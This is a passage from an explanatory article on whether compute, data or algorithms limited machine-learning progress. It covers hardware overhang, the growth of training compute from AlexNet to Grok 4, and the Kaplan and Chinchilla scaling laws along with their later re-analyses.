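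Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling brought a similar gain, and the curve had not flattened at 300 million. The number of categories mattered little, since with 30 million images, using all the categories rather than about a thousand raised the object detection score only from 31.2 to 31.9 out of 100.

Larger networks benefited more from the extra data. Training on the 300 million images instead of ImageNet raised the detection score by 3 points for a 152-layer network but by only 1.87 for a 50-layer one. An earlier study had found that performance levelled off at 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues thought this was mainly because that study had used smaller networks such as AlexNet.

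The logarithmic curve does not isolate the effect of data, because each network made four passes through its images. The network with 300 million images therefore received 30 times as much training compute as the one with 10 million. The detection scores at different stages of training show how much the extra compute mattered:

| First training set | Passes | Updates | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
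| ImageNet, 1.2 million images | 150 | 5 million | 34.5 |
| JFT, 300 million images | 1.3 | 12 million | 35.0 |
| JFT, 300 million images | 2.6 | 24 million | 36.1 |
| JFT, 300 million images | 4 | 36 million | 36.8 |

After seeing every JFT image at least once, the network was only half a point ahead of the one trained on ImageNet. Most of its eventual lead came from further training on the same images. The larger dataset was valuable largely because the network could keep learning from it for longer, which took GPU time.

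### Compute per model kept rising

This supports an objection to the whole idea that the bottleneck had moved. The networks that demonstrated the new methods and the new data all used far more compute than AlexNet:

| Network | Year | Training compute, FLOP | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Residual network, 152 layers | 2015 | up to 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 23 |
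| GNMT, English to French | 2016 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 300 |
| Transformer, big | 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 50 |
| Residual network, 101 layers, on JFT | 2017 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 200 |

The totals for the residual networks are calculated from the number of images processed and the arithmetic per image. The translation figures come from Vaswani and colleagues and probably overstate the work done, because their total for the big Transformer implies that each of the eight cards ran at 9.5 trillion FLOP/s, close to its peak, for the entire 3.5 days.

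Researchers also adjusted their plans to the processors they had. To limit training time, Kaiming He and colleagues built their networks of 50 or more layers from a type of block that needed less computation. Sun and colleagues had planned about ten passes through JFT but stopped after four, which had already taken two months on 50 Nvidia K80 cards. That is about 3,000 card-days, compared with about 12 for AlexNet.

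Measured by the gain per doubling, the case for data as the bottleneck is weaker than it looked at the time. JFT had about 250 times as many images as the ImageNet contest set, or eight doublings, and pretraining on it raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%, about 0.2 points per doubling. Going from 50 to 101 layers, which doubled the arithmetic, had added 1.1 points. The comparison is unfair to data because JFT had noisy labels and covered many categories that the test did not, and because a deeper network is also a change of design. Still, it gives no sign that more images would have helped most.

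Data attracted attention partly because its supply had not grown. Researchers got faster GPUs every year without any effort, as Sun and colleagues noted, while a larger ImageNet would have required another labelling project. The case for algorithms as a limit is stronger, because a plain 34-layer network did no better than a shallower one even when trained three times as long. Residual connections removed that limit. Any group could add them using an existing framework, and the deeper networks then needed more GPU time.

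Sun and colleagues trained on 300 million images, but searching for good training settings at that scale would have taken too much computation. They relied instead on experience with one million images, and they believed that their results therefore underestimated the benefit of more data.

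## 2012–2025: hardware overhang and the growth of training compute

Training compute rose about 200-fold between AlexNet and the 2017 experiment with 300 million photographs. The peak speed of a single graphics card rose only six- or sevenfold in those years, so most of the increase came from using more cards for longer. Manufacturers were already making such cards in large numbers for other purposes. Forecasters use "hardware overhang" to mean existing computing power that people could use at once if they had the right method or decided to pay for it.

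### Origins of the term

The idea of a hardware overhang developed in a debate about when computers might match human intelligence. One argument was that processors as powerful as a brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that programmers would then probably develop the software within another twenty years. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considered what would follow if software, rather than hardware, limited AI progress.

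Anders Sandberg summarised their case in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved comparably. He suspected that progress depended on rare inventions, which come only slightly faster when more people work on them.

If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer anyone can afford, and nobody will be able to run many copies of it. If software is the obstacle, processors will keep improving while researchers look for the method. By the time someone finds it, ordinary hardware will be much faster than the program requires, so people with that hardware can immediately run many copies of the program or run it much faster. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that people who are pessimistic about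 software should expect human-level AI to arrive later but change the world more abruptly.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software is ready. Muehlhauser and Salamon called the same situation a "computing overhang" in 2012, according to LessWrong's *Computing overhang*. Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

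These writers were thinking of the hardware for running a finished program. Training a neural network takes far more compute than running it, so the training hardware is another source of spare capacity. GPT-3 needs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, so the compute used to train it could process about 900 billion tokens. An organisation that can train such a network can therefore run many copies of it as soon as training ends.

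### A missing method or a missing budget

Hardware can go unused for two reasons. In what could be called a method overhang, the chips are good enough for a task, but nobody has a program that does it on them. In a spending overhang, the method exists and would benefit from more chips, but nobody has chosen to pay for the chips that are available. A budget decision can end a spending overhang, but a method overhang lasts until someone has the right idea, and nobody can tell how large it is before then.

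AlexNet set its record in the 2012 ImageNet contest using two gaming cards that had cost about $1,000 together, but older cards would have been fast enough. The GTX 280, released in 2008, had a lower peak speed of 622 billion FLOP/s. If a training program had used 30% of that peak, the same share that AlexNet's program achieved on its own cards, four GTX 280s would have trained the network in about a week, although their combined 4 GB of memory would barely have been enough. The hardware was therefore ready about four years before the result. The contest photographs only became available in 2010, however, so for the first two of those years researchers lacked the data as well as the method.

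More money alone would have made use of only a small part of the 2012 overhang, and the rest also required better methods for dividing the work among GPUs. Gamers owned millions of graphics cards, and the record training run used two. A company could have bought a thousand times as much computing power for $1 million, but it might not have been able to use it all to train one network. *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI, notes that most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight GPUs because few groups had the infrastructure for more. Coates and colleagues used 64 in 2013, but they needed special network connections and a redesigned neural network.

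### Old chess computers with a new program

hippke, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, tried to measure a method overhang in chess. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with 30 processors and 480 chips built specially for chess. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates how old a desktop computer could have done the same with a modern program.

In 10,000 simulated matches, hippke played the chess program Stockfish 8 against slower versions of itself and against older programs, varying the number of positions it could examine. Using old benchmarks, hippke then matched each limit to a processor speed and, less precisely, to a year.

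Stockfish 8 dropped to Kasparov's rating of 2,850 when limited to 68 million instructions per second. A 486 processor introduced in 1994 could run about 70 million, so an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue did. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that the program would still have been rated around 3,000 on a typical 1997 processor. hippke estimated that the overhang peaked at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The overhang was smaller on older machines because a very slow computer plays badly with any program.

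Several details make this an overestimate. hippke gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory, which almost no 486 had. Converting between processors by instructions per second also overstates what the old chips could do by a factor of about two, because in the benchmarks hippke cited, a Pentium examined about 20 positions per million instructions and a much newer processor about 47. One reader estimated from the same graph that Stockfish needed only about 30 times less compute than the engines of around 2000.

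Another reader pointed out that the experiment shows an overhang existed when IBM built Deep Blue, not that one exists today. Any such measurement has this limit, because it can only be made once the better method exists. The experiment also counts the compute for running the program but not for developing it. Stockfish's developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, which would have taken much longer on the computers of 1994.

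*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reverses the experiment and reports that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. Over those eight years, processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times as fast, which hippke estimated was enough to explain 30–50% of the rise in Stockfish's rating. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so hardware's share could be different in longer games.

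These numbers don't transfer directly to neural networks. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, not counting the compute used to train it.

### Andy Jones and the budgets of large companies

In *Are we in an AI overhang* (2020), Andy Jones argued that GPT-3 had revealed a large spending overhang. Jones estimated that GPT-3's training compute cost about $5 million, and labour perhaps another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. Jones thought it entirely plausible that one of them would spend $1 billion or more on a model 100 times larger.

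Jones also thought the compute could be much cheaper. The $5 million estimate assumed Nvidia V100 cards at $10,000 each, running at 30 trillion FLOP/s. By his figures, a $1,000 gaming card could reach 125 trillion FLOP/s with tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices of low-precision numbers. This would provide about 40 times as much arithmetic per dollar. He suspected that other obstacles prevented this in practice, since otherwise GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner.

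He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger within months. Nine months later he wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He still believed companies could afford vastly larger projects, but convincing the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder than he expected. Epoch AI later estimated that the training compute of leading language models grew about fivefold a year, a rate at which a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years.

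Readers had also raised technical objections. One pointed out that connecting 500,000 V100s is a different problem from connecting 500. Another argued that the supply of text would limit a much larger model before compute did. If either was right, part of the apparent spending overhang was due to a shortage of methods or data.

### Fifteen systems and a 3.4-month doubling time

Amodei and Hernandez's *AI and compute* gave the first widely known measurement of how quickly researchers were putting this capacity to use. It estimates the training compute of 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

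Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute in two ways. When a paper described the network in enough detail, they counted the arithmetic directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed, the training time, and the fraction of peak speed they assumed the program achieved, usually a third. For AlexNet, the first method gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the second gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷. For a project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, they give 1.9 × 10²¹ and 2.8 × 10²¹. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend in which compute grew more than 300,000-fold.

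"AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI analysis, estimated the compute used in the largest training runs. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the estimates showed that this compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used the most compute of the systems in the analysis.

Better chips contributed to the growth in training compute, but Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Between 2014 and 2016, the largest runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, and splitting each batch of examples among more of them brought diminishing returns. From 2016, researchers could make good use of more chips by training with much larger batches, training many networks at once, or having a program generate its own games to learn from, as AlphaGo Zero did.

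OpenAI later added ten systems from before 2012 to its analysis. Training compute across these systems had doubled about every two years since 1959, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. The estimates for the early systems are accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

### Three eras

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to be notable, for example through historical importance or more than 1,000 citations, and normally also had to learn from data, have published experiments and advance the state of the art. They counted only the compute of the final training run, because papers rarely report trial runs. To allow for errors, they repeated their trend fits on 1,000 random resamples of the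 data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two.

| Study | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and compute* | 15 | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all | 19 | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale | 72 | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
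| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale | 16 | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |

The large-scale systems were big-company projects that used far more compute than other systems of their time, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them out by eye, then found a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

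"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" places the start of faster growth in training compute around 2010, because researchers were already training large models on GPUs by then and deep networks were achieving competitive results. The data don't show a sudden jump in that year, and starting in 2012 instead barely changes the doubling time.

### Why the doubling times differ

For the period the OpenAI study covers, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero in 2017, the 31 systems in the larger collection give a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The two studies' overall results differ because the later study covers more years and separates the large-scale systems from the rest.

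Large-scale systems should be separated from the rest when estimating growth in training compute because of when they appeared. If compute grows steadily for most systems, but a few systems using a hundred times as much appear near the end of the period, a single trend line through all of them will be steeper. This makes growth look faster than either group's average over a longer period. When Sevilla and colleagues removed the large-scale systems from the AlexNet-to-AlphaZero period, the doubling time lengthened from 3.7 to 4.5 months.

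Estimates of growth in training compute depend on which system they start from. Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier, and concluded that growth had stalled. AlphaGo Zero was an unusual starting point because DeepMind had spent far more on it than was normal for a single result in 2017. Rough estimates put its cost at $35 million and GPT-3's at $4.6 million.

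Another, simpler explanation is that all systems follow one trend that slowed after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues preferred two trends because companies' budgets for a few flagship projects had changed sharply. The data include only 16 large-scale systems, too few to determine which explanation is right.

### Chips, time and money

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018, meaning those in the top ten by training compute when released.

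| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 times |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6 rather than 4.17, mainly because developers don't disclose all three for every model. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the combined growth, longer training runs for a third, and faster chips for just over a quarter.

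A buyer with a fixed budget cares about price-performance, the FLOP/s per dollar, and not just chip speed. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has risen 2.4 times a year since 2016. This cost includes energy and the hardware's price, prorated by the share of its useful life that the final run uses, so a run twice as long costs about twice as much. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million.

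Combining the two sets of figures gives an approximate split into spending, price-performance and time:

- Dividing 2.4 by 1.53, the growth in run length, leaves growth of about 1.6 times a year in the value of the hardware in use.
- Dividing 4.17 by 2.4 gives growth of about 1.7 times a year in FLOP per dollar.
- The length of the run grew about 1.5 times a year.

The price-performance figure is the least certain of these. The 95% confidence interval for the growth in cost is 2.0 to 3.1 times a year, which would put the growth in FLOP per dollar between 1.3 and 2.1 times a year. Part of that growth may come from programs that keep the chips busier. Epoch AI found a slight upward trend in utilization for the 22 models with data.

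Individual card prices provide a rough check. At its launch price, a GTX 580 offered about 3 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The gaming card in Jones's argument offered 125 billion, about 40 times as much. If that increase took the eight years from AlexNet to his post, price-performance grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. But the V100, at the price and speed in the GPT-3 estimate, offered only 3 billion, no more than the GTX 580. Most of the difference between the gaming card and the V100 comes from the higher prices of data-centre cards and from tensor cores, which gain speed by using less precise numbers. The large improvement in price-performance therefore depended mostly on using cheap cards and low-precision arithmetic.

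The growth in run length can't continue for long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth in frontier training compute at 4.8 times a year, but only 3.2 times if every run is assumed to last exactly a year. If runs start at three months and get 50% longer each year, they reach a full year in less than four years. Rather than train for more than a year, a laboratory would often do better to wait for faster chips.

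### A billionfold in 13 years

Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. That is about 1.1 billion times AlexNet's 4.6 × 10¹⁷, and the average growth per year is

(1.1 × 10⁹)^(1/13) ≈ 5.

Training compute doubled about every five months from 2012 to 2025. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need about 40,000 years to do the arithmetic for training Grok 4, and 160,000 such chips would need three months.

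If chip speed had grown by a factor of 1.41 a year over the whole period, it would have risen about 90-fold, nearly the same increase that Moore's law gives. Faster chips can therefore account for a factor of roughly 100 in the growth of training compute, while more chips and longer runs must account for a factor of about 10 million.

In 2012, the world had far more processors than anyone used for training, but each laboratory could use only those it could afford and connect. Researchers could therefore be short of compute despite a large hardware overhang. GPUs reduced the price of a first convincing result to about $1,000, and such results led companies to pay for larger runs.

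### Which systems count

These growth rates describe the systems that people chose to study. OpenAI picked results that were well known and had used a lot of compute for their time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as notable if it meets any one of several criteria, including a development cost of more than $1 million. A model can therefore enter the sample because it was expensive, so the sample is a poor basis for measuring how much compute notable research needs.

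Choosing the frontier models by their training compute is a reasonable way to measure how much the largest projects use, but it reveals little about a typical project. Even in OpenAI's sample, DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet did the year before. Amodei and Hernandez also listed recent important results that had needed only modest amounts of compute.

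Trends based only on record-setting systems are especially unreliable. Sevilla and colleagues warned against using them because only seven to nine such systems cover the years after 2015, and including or omitting two of DeepMind's Go programs noticeably changes the estimated growth rate.

The basic finding holds for different selections of models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024), which used three times as many estimates, found that compute for notable models had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010 (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6). Compute for frontier models, leading language models and the top models of individual companies had recently grown 4 to 5 times a year. The slower growth of large-scale systems in the 2022 study did not last. If that trend had continued from its value of 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022, it would have reached about 1.4 × 10²⁵ by mid-2025,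 about 35 times less than the estimate for Grok 4. Grok 4 is a record rather than a typical large system, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Forecasts that cost would end the growth

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) argued that the growth in compute OpenAI had measured would soon make the largest experiments unaffordable. A simple calculation supports him. Amodei and Hernandez believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars. If that hardware cost $5 million, and each year compute grew by a factor of 11.5 and FLOP per dollar by a factor of 1.7, the hardware for one run would cost nearly $500 billion in 2024 and over $3 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is more than three times the $1 trillion a year that Amodei and Hernandez gave for the world's hardware spending.

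Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser similarly extended the 3.4-month trend in 2022. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary of the report, Lohn and Musser concluded that cost, hardware availability and engineering difficulties made the growth unsustainable, and that it might already be slowing.

They and Carey were right that the 3.4-month doubling time could not last. Had it continued after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run in mid-2025 would have used about 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. Growth slowed but did not stop. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times.

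Spending also rose far beyond what a research budget could have supported. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Much of that pays for running models for customers rather than training. Amodei and Hernandez anticipated this in 2018, noting that companies already used most of their neural network compute to run models and could therefore afford many more chips. Forecasts that treated training only as an expense left out the revenue from customers, which could pay for the next training run.

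It is unclear whether the compute used in the largest training runs is still growing fivefold a year. In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest known to Epoch AI. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing enough to estimate their compute, or growth may have slowed. The supply of hardware is growing more slowly than training compute did. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the record computing power of a single data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

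If training runs grow faster than the supply of chips, they use a larger share of that supply each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Using all of it would have increased their capacity three- to fivefold, no more than the largest training runs had been growing each year.

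## 2020–2024: scaling laws as a test of which input is short

A laboratory that doubles its training compute can use the increase to train a larger network, to train on more data, or both. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers measured how much each choice lowers the error and derived formulas that let them calculate the result of the doubling test.

### Error falls as a power of the data

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, and looked for the network size that gave the lowest error on new examples for each portion. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. In every field, the error followed a power law:

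error = a × m^(−b),

where m is the amount of training data, a is a constant for the task, and b determines how quickly the error falls. Each doubling of the data therefore lowers the error by the same percentage.

| Task | b | Fall in error per doubling | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
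| Translation | 0.128 | 8% | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times |

The last two columns are calculated from the exponents. The fields measure error differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. No curve can fall forever, because some errors are unavoidable.

Better methods moved the curve down without making it steeper. When Hestness and colleagues trained their character model with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, the error was about 5% lower than with plain gradient descent. At an exponent of 0.094, achieving the same reduction with more data would take about 1.7 times as much text.

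Hestness and colleagues named three possible limits to further progress: too little data, slow computation, and irreducible error. Compute limited their own experiments. The largest networks ran out of GPU memory, the longest training run took six weeks, and the word models never trained on more than 40% of the text in the collection.

A power law for data alone can't show whether a larger network would have helped more. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) similarly objected that the earlier power laws gave no way to predict a particular model's performance.

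### The advice to build larger models

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI varied the size of the network, the amount of text and the compute. When the other inputs were plentiful, doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5% and doubling the text lowered it by about 6%. Doubling the compute, if used in the best way, lowered it by about 3%. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40.

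"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also calculated the best use of a fixed amount of compute, C. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, and the number of tokens as only C^0.27. By this estimate, a laboratory with a hundred times the compute should train a network 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much text. The paper therefore suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." It also recommended stopping training well before the loss levels off, because a large network learns more from each token.

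Kaplan and colleagues noticed that this advice could not hold indefinitely. It increased the amount of data so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss their data formula allowed. The two predictions met at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, although each value could be wrong by a factor of ten. OpenAI's GPT-3 came within a factor of three of that compute later the same year, even though Kaplan and colleagues had described the point as many orders of magnitude away.

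Other developers also made their models larger without using more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, but trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice at DeepMind. They trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. From these runs they estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways:

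1. They trained networks of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and recorded which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.50.
2. They chose nine amounts of compute and trained networks of many sizes with each. Very small networks did badly because they could not represent enough, and very large ones because they saw too little text. The best size lay between these extremes and grew as C^0.49.
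3. They fitted one formula to the results of all the runs. It gave C^0.46.

All three methods suggested that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. To test this, the group trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3.

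The two models also differed in optimiser and mix of training text, so the split may not account for the whole gain. The group ran a smaller, better-controlled experiment at 10²¹ FLOP, where Kaplan's rule called for 4.7 billion parameters and the new estimate for 2.9 billion. They trained a network close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

### The formula and the square root of compute

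The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- L is the predicted loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The fitted value is 1.69.
- N is the number of parameters. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
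- D is the number of training tokens. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of them, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D. With a fixed amount of compute, a network with 1% more parameters can therefore train on only about 1% fewer tokens. The split is best when such a change has no effect on the loss, because the gain from the extra parameters equals the harm from the missing tokens. This happens when

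α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

If α and β are equal, this equation fixes the ratio of D to N. Because the product of parameters and tokens is proportional to compute, each then grows as the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If α and β differ, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), which gives exponents of 0.45 and 0.55 with the constants above.

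Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. By their first method, a network with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, far more than any laboratory was then using.

### GPT-3 and Chinchilla under the doubling test

For GPT-3, the two terms that depend on the training run are

406.4 ÷ (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 ≈ 0.061 for model size,

410.7 ÷ (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 ≈ 0.251 for data.

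Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the first term by 2^(−0.34), or 0.79, which lowers the loss by 0.013. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the second term by 0.82, which lowers the loss by 0.044. Both changes double the training compute, but doubling the tokens lowers the loss about 3.5 times as much. The formula describes models trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's training method, so it fits GPT-3 only approximately.

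For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.083 and 0.163, and doubling the data helps about 1.6 times as much as doubling the size.

By this test, GPT-3 was short of data for its compute. Text was not scarce, at least at DeepMind. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens from the MassiveText collection. Chinchilla was later trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same collection, without one full pass through the books, the news or the computer code. Only the Wikipedia articles and part of the web pages were repeated.

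The developers of these large models therefore trained on too little text, even though they already had more, because they lacked a correct estimate of how much the extra text was worth. As long as there is unused text, a laboratory can choose any split between parameters and tokens, and compute limits how far it can increase both together. Data limit training in a stricter sense only when the supply of text runs out.

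### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the small number that multiplies the gradient in each update. Training programs usually raise it during a warm-up period and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, in all their runs. When they measured the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high, so the network did worse than it would have with a schedule made for a shorter run.

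Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the procedure in stages. The table gives the exponent for the best number of parameters.

| Procedure | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, before correcting for batch size | 0.88 |
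| Reproduction by Porian and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's arithmetic | 0.71 |
| With a shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| With the learning rate lowered to suit each run | 0.57 |
| With settings tuned for each network size, and no lowering | 0.50 |

The last layer gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. Counts that left this layer out missed about 10% of the arithmetic in the largest networks but about 90% in the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the best total training length for some small networks. Those networks needed extra text to get past it. Batches of half a million tokens also gave the small networks only a few hundred updates.

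Porian and colleagues found that adapting the learning-rate schedule to each run hardly mattered, and they matched Chinchilla's exponent without lowering the rate at all. Hoffmann and colleagues had found a better way to split compute between model size and training data, but they were wrong about why their result differed from that of Kaplan and colleagues.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They took the Chinchilla formula, left out the embedding parameters (which turn tokens into lists of numbers) as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and simulated networks in Kaplan's range of sizes. The resulting exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's final 0.73, even though the formula's own exponent is near 0.5. By this calculation, parameter counting explains almost all of the gap, whereas in Porian's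 experiments it explains about two-fifths.

The faults distorted the results for small networks most, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really did. This error makes little difference within the range of the experiments. But GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than the largest network in Kaplan's study, and extrapolating that far with a wrong exponent gives a very different model size.

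### The 2024 re-analysis

Hoffmann's three methods also gave conflicting results. At Chinchilla's level of compute, the fitted formula put the best ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods put it at about 20, the ratio the group used. To investigate, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the results of 245 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024).

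The reported uncertainty had also looked suspiciously small. Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify it. The original group confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The published formula also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

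The corrected formula is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

It gives the following results for the two models:

| Model and constants | Size term | Data term | Gain from doubling size | Gain from doubling data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, published | 0.061 | 0.251 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| GPT-3, corrected | 0.059 | 0.132 | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Chinchilla, published | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
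| Chinchilla, corrected | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

With the corrected constants, doubling Chinchilla's data helps almost exactly as much as doubling its size, as it should for a compute-optimal model. GPT-3 is still short of data, but doubling its data now helps only 2.3 times as much as doubling its size.

OpenAI would have made the best use of GPT-3's compute by training a model with about 53 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The formula predicts that, with a similar balance of parameters and tokens, OpenAI could have reached the same loss as GPT-3 with about 40% less compute. Some later estimates count this saving as algorithmic progress.

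The constants are still uncertain, especially B, whose standard error is more than half its value. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the practical guidance still held after deliberate changes to the inputs of the fit.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters may not stay constant as compute (C) grows. *Skaling* (2026) reported that it fell roughly as C^(−0.14), which would make the data requirement grow as C^0.43, a little more slowly than the square root of compute. Extrapolating those results to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the compute of the paper's largest experiments, gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla formula fitted to the same data gives about 380. A formula that fits existing runs well can therefore be a poor guide to a run ten times larger.

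### Training beyond the compute-optimal point

The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it does not account for the compute used to run the model afterward. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a smaller model uses less compute. A developer that expects many users can save compute overall by training a smaller model for longer.

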